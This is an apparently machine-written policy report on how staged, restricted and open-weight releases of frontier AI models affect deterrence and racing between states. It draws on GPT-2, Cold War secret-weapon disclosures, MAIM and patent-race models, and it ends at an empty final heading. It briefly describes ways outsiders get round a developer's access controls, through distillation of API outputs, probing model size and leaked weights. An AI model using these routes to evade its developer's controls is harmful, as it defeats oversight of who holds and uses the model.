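# Staged and restricted release of frontier AI models and their effects on security between states

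## The ways to release a model and what each one exposes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer must decide who may use it, who may hold a copy, and how much others can learn about it. Under a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and checks the effects before each one. Under a restricted release, it gives the model only to selected users, such as vetted cyber defenders. Staged release began in 2019 as a response to spam and fake news. But foreign governments also watch these releases, and what they see, use or copy can change how they act.

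### Weights, hosted access and know-how

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without its maker. A working model also needs an architecture (the code that fixes its structure) and inference code (the code that runs it), but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders can easily write the inference code themselves or have a chatbot write it. The paper puts the usual size of a weights file at under 256 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive, at a time when the computing to train a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million.

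With hosted access, the model file stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests and receive answers through a website or an API, an interface for other programs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Hosting lets the developer allow certain uses of the tool without handing over the information.

The third thing a developer can lose is know-how, meaning the methods, data recipes and engineering experience needed to build a model. A state that obtains the weights can run the current model, but it needs know-how and a lot of computing power to build the next one. Sometimes a developer instead publishes its training code and withholds the weights. Seger and colleagues note that few actors could then afford to train a frontier model themselves, and they list large technology companies, well-funded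 start-ups and states. Withholding only the weights therefore hinders a hobbyist much more than a government.

Microsoft researchers more or less tried to publish enough for good uses but too little for bad ones with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had a fully working chatbot. Shevlane takes this to show that, in general, "how to" information has no such middle ground.

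### The range of choices, step by step

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, drawn from systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Public debate, by contrast, tends to treat release as either open or closed. Gating, which means choosing who gets access, is a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also separates the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may obtain that capability.

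Two changes make Solaiman's list more useful for studying relations between states. The first is to treat staging as a timetable for moving along the range rather than as a point on it. The second is to split the "fully closed" level into systems the developer has announced and systems nobody outside the developer has heard of. Neither kind is available to users, but the difference matters a great deal to a foreign intelligence analyst.

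The range of release options starts with internal use only. The developer's staff benefit from the model and outsiders are meant to learn nothing, although employees who change jobs take ideas with them.

The next option is to announce a model without giving outsiders access. This is purely a capability demonstration, meaning public evidence that a developer has a model able to do something, whether or not others may use it. Google first presented its image generator Imagen this way, as DeepMind did its language model Gopher. Solaiman observes that developers may pick flattering samples, for example by showing only animals or human silhouettes, so outsiders learn that the capability exists but not how reliable it is.

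Giving selected users access exposes the model's outputs to people outside the developer. Anthropic released Claude Mythos this way through a programme called Project Glasswing, withholding it from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. The developer can refuse access to any individual, but it can't fully police the users it accepts, who may share a screen or a password.

When a developer releases a model to everyone through an API only, it keeps the weights. It can monitor how people use the model, limit the number of requests, and cut off accounts. But anyone with an account can collect the model's outputs and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. Outsiders can also learn about the model itself through the API. For example, people outside OpenAI worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind its API by probing it with a testing tool from the research collective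 EleutherAI.

A gated download gives the weights to approved applicants, but it has a poor record of keeping them from spreading further. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model case by case in 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly within a week. Weights can also leak early when a developer plans to host a model first and publish them later. Those of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into its hosted phase.

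Open-weight release, at the far end of the range, lets anyone download the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stress that a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release. The developer also loses sight of who is using the model and for what. But users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to neglected languages, and study its internals, and countries without a leading lab get a share in the technology. Most such releases leave out the training data and training pipeline, so the developer keeps much of the know-how. Licence terms do little to stop a foreign military from using a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight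 models, which the licence expressly forbade.

| Step | The fact that the capability exists | Outputs | Weights | Methods | Whom the developer can refuse | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Hidden, barring leaks | None | None | Only through leaks and departing staff | Everyone outside | Yes |
| Announcement without access | Public | Chosen samples | None | Whatever the announcement describes | Everyone, as users; nobody, as readers | No: the news stays out |
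| Access for selected users | Usually public | Flow to the selected users | None | A little, by probing | Anyone, by name | Access yes; outputs already taken, no |
| API-only access for all | Public | Flow to anyone with an account | None | Somewhat more, by probing at scale | Accounts it can identify | Access yes; outputs already taken, no |
| Gated download | Public | Unlimited for holders | With approved holders, and with everyone after a leak | Architecture, plus any published documents | Applicants, until someone leaks | No, in practice |
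| Open weights | Public | Unlimited | With everyone | Architecture, plus any published documents | Nobody | No |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical line where weights become publicly downloadable, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down. LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after Meta released them to approved researchers, so it seems safer to draw the line one step earlier, at the gated download.

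### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). It wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried people would use the model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication.

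OpenAI then released progressively larger versions, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. (The original post gave slightly lower counts for the smaller versions.) Meanwhile, four academic partners had early access to study the larger models. The standard agreement barred partners from passing the model on and required them to submit a progress report every four weeks and to provide any manuscript for safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.

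After nine months of staged release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in their follow-up, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that they had found no direct misuse in the public forums they monitored. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and it had declined by mid-May. Partners at Cornell University showed readers hand-picked fake news stories generated by the models. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two largest versions scored about 75%, statistically level with real *New York Times* articles. A later Cornell test without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. The last delay therefore probably held back less than the earlier ones.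 OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy.

OpenAI's follow-up report on GPT-2 contains very little about states. OpenAI sorted malicious actors into three tiers, with state-sponsored groups at the top, and said that this tier was the hardest to observe. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but the report doesn't describe what they did. OpenAI concluded that staged release mainly affects the low and middle tiers. It also couldn't measure its lead over other labs. It was unsure beforehand how soon they would publish something similar, and it largely failed to find out how far attempts at replication had got. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University replicated the model, and the Brown group published its version.

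Criticism had begun much earlier. In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that journalists had got access before researchers and that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also rejected the company's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that means telling a vendor about a flaw and publishing once the vendor has fixed it, but fake news has no vendor and OpenAI had set no date for release. The November release resolved the complaint about the date. EFF also argued that powerful actors could recreate the model anyway, and that point has held up well.

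*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching and research group fast.ai, set out the case for release but didn't claim to settle whether OpenAI should have released the model. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed the accusation that OpenAI was seeking hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, arguing that AI research can't last unless researchers consider how people will misuse what they release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early testers, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

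### From staging to control over access

Structured access is a controlled interaction in which the user can neither misuse the system nor get around the limits by modifying or rebuilding it. Shevlane doesn't count the release of GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and OpenAI couldn't control how people used them once they had been downloaded. The release of GPT-3 through an API in 2020 came much closer. OpenAI approved users, classified uses as safe, banned or subject to case-by-case review, and could change the rules later.

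An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that someone who receives a copy of a model can use the technology but has no say over how others use it. Spreading a tool also doesn't necessarily spread power, because those who already have power may gain most from a free copy, as police would from a wider supply of handcuffs. This reply is partly persuasive, but power stays concentrated in the developer unless a government or some other body governs its choices. Shevlane also suggests that developers could use structured access to refuse governments that want AI for political repression, in which case a company would be making a kind of foreign policy through its terms of service.

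Seger and colleagues applied the argument to open weights. They argue only that publishing certain very powerful models would be too dangerous at first, and that it may become safe as society's defences improve. A full case against opening a model also has to establish marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

Of the papers discussed here, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) is the closest to the concerns of states. It treats openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. Sharing code and science narrows the gaps between developers, so more of them are near the front at the same time. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with rivals a few weeks behind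 may not be able to.

Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps outsiders prepare and shows a government when and where it would have to intervene to keep control of advanced AI, but it may also worsen the race to develop it. He goes no further than this, which was reasonable in 2017, when there were few cases to study.

### Users, attackers and rival states

Any release has three audiences: users who want to get work done, attackers who want help doing harm, and rival states that want to know how far ahead the other side is. One government can belong to all three when its clerks use the model, its hackers abuse it, and its planners draw conclusions from it. Blocking accounts may slow the clerks and the hackers, but the planners can learn what they need from the announcement alone.

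Suppose country B has been preparing to sabotage country A's power grid, and a developer in A shows a model that finds and repairs flaws in grid software. B's planners can react in several ways.

- Deterrence is stopping a rival from acting by making it expect the act to fail or cost too much. B calls off the sabotage because it expects A to have closed the holes.
- Deflection is turning a rival's effort elsewhere without stopping it. B moves its engineers from attacking A's grid to securing its own.
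- Pursuit is a rival speeding up its own development because of what it has learned of another's progress. B doubles the budget for a model of its own.

The same demonstration could deter B, deflect its efforts elsewhere, prompt it to pursue the capability itself, or produce a mixture of these, even if B has no access to the model. Access adds a separate risk of copying. As access widens, B can copy first the model's outputs and eventually its weights, picking up some of the methods along the way. If showing a capability mostly deters or deflects B, a developer might accept some copying in exchange for a convincing demonstration. If it mostly prompts pursuit, even an announcement without access does damage.

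## When showing a capability deters a rival

Strategists debated whether governments should reveal secret weapons long before AI developers faced a similar choice. The choice is hardest when a capability would lose much of its value if the enemy learned of it, usually because it exploits a weakness that the enemy can repair. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) calls these clandestine capabilities. For example, a trick for disabling enemy missiles may not work at all once the enemy knows about it, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

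A capability cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. If the owner claims to have the capability but offers no proof, the rival may think it is bluffing. If the owner proves the claim, the rival can start work on a countermeasure. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth in response to an American nuclear attack, but does not tell the Americans about it.

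### When it pays to reveal a secret

Green and Long's answer depends on how unique the capability is within the owner's arsenal and how quickly and cheaply the rival could counter it. A state with several ways of doing the same job can lose one and still do that job. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an *International Security* podcast about their article, Long says the ideal capability to reveal is one the owner could do without and the rival would need a long time to counter. A unique and easily countered capability should stay secret.

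According to East German intelligence sources, CANOPY WING was an American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Moscow's false account of the incident. The United States had other ways of listening, and Green and Long think it could expect the Soviet air defence bureaucracy to resist an expensive overhaul of its procedures.

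Green and Long's main case is the American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s this gave the United States a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get elsewhere, and American officials feared that the Soviets would soon build quieter submarines if they found out. The Soviets learned of the tracking anyway from a spy ring in the US Navy, and responded by building longer-range missiles, which let them keep the submarines close to home and protect them there. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability and believed that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines whatever they knew. Admirals then discussed the subject openly before Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a "mountain" of American military and industrial strength too high to climb.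 Long judges the disclosure fairly effective, though an American official's recollection is better evidence of the plan than of its effect in Moscow.

A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a capability is strictly the ability to do something, not the hardware that does it. A navy might therefore prove that it can hit ships from a certain distance without releasing the missile's technical data. Similarly, a developer that offers a model through an API shows the outputs but withholds the weights.

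### Bombers, stealth and a rigged missile test

A state can reveal a weapon to deter a rival or to provoke it into spending money badly. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) covers both aims, and several of its Cold War cases are examples of the second.

The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly. The bomber was designed to fly under Soviet radar, and the Soviet Union had long spent heavily on air defence, about 15% of its military budget even after intercontinental missiles arrived. American strategists expected a publicly known new bomber to keep the Soviet Union spending on air defence instead of on weapons that threatened the United States.

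The United States disclosed its stealth aircraft in stages. The trade press reported in 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for designs that could escape radar, but the government kept the details secret. In August 1980, with an election approaching, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly", partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, which President Reagan later revived. The Pentagon unveiled the F-117 stealth aircraft only in November 1988, five years after it had become operational, and displayed the B-2 bomber twelve days later. Secrecy had been the B-2 programme's first priority and added perhaps 10 to 15% to its cost. After the F-117's deployment, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year. American officials could also estimate that the risk of disclosure was small, because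 a Soviet radar designer, Adolf Tolkachev, had been spying for them. A 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade.

In the Homing Overlay Experiment, a set of four American missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984, the testers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, the testers did not use the explosive but illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and officials announced a success. The deception was first meant to deny the Soviets accurate information, and later to make them spend money on their own defence system and on countering the American one. The Pentagon abandoned the deception partly because the early misses had made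 it hard to fake a reliable system, and partly because discovery would have damaged the American reputation for technological superiority.

In these cases, American planners mostly wanted the Soviets to move money into defence, which this report calls deflection. Mahnken writes much more about deflection than about attacks that a rival called off. He does give one clear example of a disclosure meant to deter. The US Air Force revealed a secret satellite-watching programme partly to discourage interference with American satellites. He also warns against expecting the Cold War results again, because China is a different sort of competitor. The Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of America's, so the United States could win even an inefficient spending contest.

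### Can a demonstration stop a crisis?

In 1982 the US Air Force asked the research organisation RAND whether unveiling a hidden weapon could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. The memo that followed became *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (Lewis, 1989). Lewis recognised that if the United States hid its best weapons too well, the Soviets might overrate their own chances and start a war. But he concluded that revealing a weapon during a crisis would seldom, if ever, be worthwhile.

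His first reason was that the people who understand a technical revelation are usually specialists on junior staffs, and its importance gets distorted or diluted on the way up to the leaders who need deterring. He also argued that states get into crises for political reasons, which a new estimate of the military balance may not change. Finally, the rivalry continues even after a successful revelation, and the rival will work on a response. Long makes the same point in the International Security podcast, saying that unless the revealing state locks in its political gain, the other side can fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later.

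Lewis saw more promise in occasionally revealing capabilities in peacetime. After a few surprises, enemy planners might worry about what else they had missed, and their leaders might trust the planners' estimates less. The effect on deterrence would be modest and slow. Achieving it would require a detailed understanding of how the enemy assesses military power, as well as channels that the enemy believes.

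A newer model is kinder to revelation in a crisis. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describe a game between an aggressor and a defender, neither of which knows the other's full strength or resolve. They find three reasons to reveal a secret capability:

- To substitute for a direct show of force. This works when the revealing state really is much stronger and its rival hasn't noticed.
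- To reduce risk. Here the two sides are about equally strong, but one is gambling, and the revelation reminds its leaders what they could lose.
- To compensate for weakness. A state whose forces have done badly in another war shows a new weapon so that rivals don't mark down its strength too far. The report expects Russia to do this after its poor performance in Ukraine.

All three work by correcting the rival's estimate of the military balance. The first also requires the rival to see the revelation and draw the intended conclusion, and Lewis expected trouble there. His doubts seem to apply more strongly to AI than to aircraft. Even specialists find it hard to judge a new model's military value, and a head of government in a crisis would get that judgement third hand.

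### Verifying, countering and copying an AI model

A government that hopes to deter a rival by showing that a model is very good at finding software flaws needs the rival to believe the demonstration. States have faked demonstrations before. In 1955 the Soviet Air Force flew its small fleet of M-4 bombers over a parade in a way that made the fleet look much larger. An AI developer can also mislead, by choosing flattering examples. But hosted access, unlike a parade, lets a rival test the capability on problems of its own choosing. A restricted release gives the rival weaker evidence. The rival can read accounts from selected users, or check a flaw that the model found once the software's maker has repaired it and published the details. One confirmed flaw proves that the model can succeed, but not how often it fails or how much human help it needed.

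A model that can keep finding software flaws is harder to counter than a single flaw. A rival can fix one flaw quickly by changing a few lines of code and distributing a patch, and Long uses this as his standard example of a weakness that is quick to fix. The model is more like the American "mountain" of the 1980s, because the rival has to keep responding to it. The rival could disconnect important systems from networks, switch to forms of attack that don't depend on software, or search all its own code first. It could do that search much faster with a comparable model, so having one may be the best countermeasure.

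Software differs from bombers most in how easily a rival can copy it. The Soviets could read about stealth in 1975, but they still needed designers, test ranges, factories and years of work. In 1984 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought any Soviet stealth aircraft probably wouldn't enter service before the 1990s. A state that steals a bomber's plans still has to build each aircraft, while a state that obtains a model's weights can run as many copies as it has computers for. Even without the weights, a state may learn from a demonstration that an approach works and stop funding alternatives. If it has access to the model, it can also collect outputs for distillation. The need for computing power and know-how slows copying, but neither is as visible or as specialised as a bomber factory.

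A copy also does more damage than a countermeasure. If the Soviets had learned to detect the B-2, the United States would have lost an advantage, but a rival that copies a model that can find software flaws can also use it against its maker. Green and Long's uniqueness condition concerns what else the owner has, and their second condition concerns countermeasures, so neither fully captures this danger. The journal later published an exchange about it between Green and Long and two critics, Allison and Herzog, titled "Correspondence: Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks" (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). For AI, the time a rival needs to make a copy should be considered alongside the other conditions, because it sets a rough limit on how long the demonstration can deter by itself.

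Hands-on access to a model makes a demonstration more convincing to a rival, but it also makes the model easier to copy. A restricted release protects the model better, but the rival has to take more of the developer's claims on trust.

Mahnken argues, however, that a state has less to lose by revealing a capability if it can quickly develop the next one. A developer with a stronger model already in training is in that position. It can show its current model, accept that rivals will eventually match it, and hope that they worry about its successor.

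### Releases as signals of intent

Most people who decide on AI releases work for companies and are usually thinking about customers. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable by sending costly signals. A costly signal is a statement or action that will harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if the sender doesn't follow through.

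CSET divides these signals by when the cost falls. A company ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models and would be embarrassed to break the promise. It sinks costs when it builds test facilities, because it spends the money at the start and can't recover it. Instalment costs come later and recur, as with continuing checks on how a data centre uses its chips. Reducible costs, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret, fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back.

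A delayed release can be a signal of this kind. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classes the delay as an instalment cost and reads it as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. By contrast, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT appears to have spurred other companies into frantic corner-cutting. A delay has the same weakness as the Doomsday Machine, because it reassures only those who know that a finished model is being held back.

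Companies can also send military signals by accident. Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. A company may insist that it acts independently of its government, but foreign planners don't have to believe it. CSET also notes that messages from companies and governments can reinforce or contradict each other. The Pentagon could try to coordinate what it revealed about the B-2, whereas an AI company may announce a model in the middle of its government's negotiations.

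### Letting rivals watch

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a case in which the state without the capability does the deterring. They expect a state to fear for its survival if a rival is about to be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the rival's project, starting perhaps with cyberattacks on data centres and going as far as missile strikes. The prospect of sabotage would deter the leading state from racing ahead. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They argue that it is the default situation and that governments should make it more stable.

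MAIM can't work unless rivals can see each other's progress. A state that doesn't know about a project can't threaten it in time, and a state that can't check whether a rival has slowed down will be tempted to race in secret. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who favours MAIM should therefore want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign states can keep monitoring their progress and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice to protect the weights as strongly as possible.

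Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about 70% to the claim that China will expect to be almost wholly disempowered if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China delays American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. The argument needs all three claims to hold, and the combined probability is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and he treats the claims as largely independent.

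Critics dispute every step of this argument. Nuclear weapons may protect a state even against a rival with superintelligence, which would give it less reason to panic. China may see no need for sabotage because it expects to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing weights, and it may also fear retaliation. AI progress also has no obvious equivalent to a missile launch, so a leader can advance in small steps without ever crossing a line that everyone recognises. Supporters reply that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never said exactly which Russian incursion would lead it to shoot down an aircraft, and Russia presumably still holds back. A state could also use small acts of sabotage to show where the line is. A deeper problem is that a leading state has a strong reason to hide what it is doing if it believes that visible racing will bring sabotage. Delaney acknowledges that its best strategy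 might be not to race visibly.

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a company that builds AGI, an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, will by default hide it for months. He worries mainly about the effects of this secrecy at home, where a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would hold enormous power. He guesses that three to nine months already pass between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement. A rival that accepts this guess should assume, whenever a capability is announced, that something better already exists.

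Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by intensifying the race. He changed his mind because he expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn the important facts through espionage. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. He now wants developers to publish what their best internal systems can do, explain why they consider them safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study them through an API. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists, and he accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner.

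Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against secrecy that hides a project only from the developer's own public. It is weaker if rivals could still put in more effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the powers are not yet in a full race to AGI, and that one state's behaviour can change whether another joins in. Formal models of technology races and the record of how China reacted to particular releases bear directly on this disagreement. Even on Kokotajlo's view, spies can tell a government roughly what a rival has, but it may take a public demonstration to persuade its leaders to pay attention.

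### Showing power without showing restraint

A deterrent threat works only if the rival expects to be safer when it holds back. If a demonstration convinces a government that it will soon be helpless whatever it does, waiting looks more dangerous than acting. Patell and Guest argue that the United States could provoke a preventive war this way even if AI never gives it the decisive advantage that others fear.

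The bargaining theory behind the CSIS model explains why the same demonstration can calm one crisis and cause another. States may fight because they misjudge each other's strength, and showing a capability can correct that mistake. But they may also fight because one side is gaining power and can't credibly promise not to use it later. Showing a capability may worsen the other side's fear of that future, especially if it reveals a steep upward trend. Showing an existing bomber mostly changes estimates of the present balance of power, while showing a frontier AI model also gives rivals evidence about the models that will follow it.

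Patell and Guest therefore propose that the United States demonstrate restraint by trying to convince other states that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it easily could. They identify two obstacles. First, breaking a promise may seem much less damaging once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. A president's public pledge, for example, puts American credibility at stake, but a country that no longer needs its rivals' cooperation has little reason to care what they think. Second, the people in charge may be replaced, or may change their minds once domination is within reach.

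Some measures would try to remove the option rather than deter its use. The United States could require its models, in their specifications, to respect other states' sovereignty, or use hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. Other states would still need a way to verify these limits and to check that nobody could secretly train a replacement without them. Peaceful and hostile uses of the technology also overlap. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, observes that a satellite net for clearing debris closely resembles an anti-satellite weapon. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in a power grid's software so that they can be repaired is finding the same flaws an attacker would need.

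Full reassurance may not be necessary, however. Rivals can doubt that AI will ever give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy them. Each doubt reduces how much restraint Washington would have to prove. A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case Washington's promise of restraint has to hold only until the rival catches up. But a developer's demonstration can weaken some of these doubts in an afternoon, while the measures that would reassure a rival take much longer to build and verify.

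## When an announcement makes a rival speed up

A developer that announces progress tells its rivals that the goal can be reached and that they are behind. Knowing that the goal can be reached encourages a rival to spend more, because its effort is less likely to be wasted. Knowing that it is behind may make a rival hurry if it thinks it can still catch up, or save its money if it thinks it has already lost.

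Economists first studied this problem in companies racing for patents. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, described a race in which the firms don't know how hard the research is. When one firm completes an intermediate step, its rival is less likely to win because the gap has widened. But the rival also learns that the project may be easier than it feared, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" The rival's response depends on which effect is larger.

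A rumour may be enough to start a new effort. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### Leads that a rival can and cannot catch

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm that is behind will keep trying. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and the research is profitable for one firm but loses money if two pursue it to the end. The follower can never overtake the leader in experience. It could still make the discovery first by luck, but it drops out at once, however small the leader's head start. Both firms know that the leader will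 be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even against a competitor. The follower would have to quit then, so it saves money by quitting now.

The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can become the more likely winner. This can happen when the research has separate stages, because the follower may finish the first stage before the leader does. It can also happen when the leader sees the follower's spending only after a delay and responds too late. A lead is contestable if a rival has a realistic chance of overturning it in such ways, and uncatchable otherwise. Most leads in frontier AI look contestable, because new methods can change who is ahead and developers learn about each other's internal models late.

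Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studied whether a firm should reveal progress that nobody else can see. Each firm needs two breakthroughs to win the patent, and a firm that has made the first can prove it without giving away any technical secrets. The news discourages a rival that has made no breakthrough, so it cuts its effort, but a rival that has also made one learns that the race is close and works harder.

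A firm that reveals a breakthrough is therefore betting that its rival is still stuck. Kocourek's numerical results show that a firm reveals immediately only when the research is hard, because the rival will probably stay stuck for a long time. When the research is easy, neither firm reveals anything. At moderate difficulty, a successful firm would like to reveal but prefers to wait for its rival to do so first. Once one firm has revealed its success, the other never reveals its own, so the firm that revealed has to guess how close its rival is.

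Ding describes two newer working papers on the same question. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the news deters rivals more than it encourages them. If so, voluntary announcements are a biased sample, because firms that expected to provoke their rivals kept quiet. Even if most announcements on record discouraged rivals, that wouldn't prove that revealing a breakthrough usually does.

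Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, found that a leader sometimes discloses results to show that it won't give up and to push its rival out, even though the rival learns something useful from them.

Silence can discourage a rival too. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, studied firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. The longer a firm goes without succeeding or hearing that its rival has, the more it suspects that the stage is impossible. A firm that succeeds early discloses its solution to collect a reward, even though this lets its rival start on the next stage. If it succeeds later, it hides the solution in the hope that its rival will soon give up. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps a surprising result secret may leave rivals doubting an approach that works.

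### A safety warning that also reveals progress

The firms in these models disclose their progress to gain an advantage over a rival or to collect a reward. Ding asks what happens when a laboratory has a safety reason to disclose. His motivating case is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing in April 2026, in which the company warned defenders about a danger and also revealed to competitors that it could build a model capable of causing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

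Ding's model has two laboratories, A and B. Laboratory A has just finished a safety evaluation. Only A knows whether it found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and how much of a burden reporting the evidence would be, including independent checks and removing details that would help attackers. Advanced laboratories find such evidence more often, but others find it too.

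If A has found such evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. If it hasn't, it has nothing to certify and must stay silent. Defenders respond to a warning with protective measures, such as patching software. Laboratory B then decides whether to keep to its schedule or accelerate, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. The warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't show whether A is advanced, so B has to infer that.

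B gains v_H from accelerating if A is advanced and v_L if it isn't. Ding assumes that v_H is larger, because B has more to gain from moving early when A threatens to take a market that B could still win. Accelerating costs B an amount c. It costs a further h once the danger is confirmed, because an accident would hurt B as well. If B thinks there is a probability m that A is advanced, its average gain from accelerating after a warning is m × v_H + (1 − m) × v_L − c − h. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile when m is at least

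u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Publishing a warning gives A a benefit, b, which combines its own protection from an accident with any outside reward, such as publicity or a subsidy. A also bears the reporting cost and, if B accelerates, a further loss. That loss is K_H for an advanced laboratory and a smaller K_L for one that isn't advanced, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. An advanced laboratory will therefore sometimes stay silent when a less advanced one with the same evidence and reporting cost would speak. B knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a report that every laboratory had to publish.

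### Ding's example in numbers

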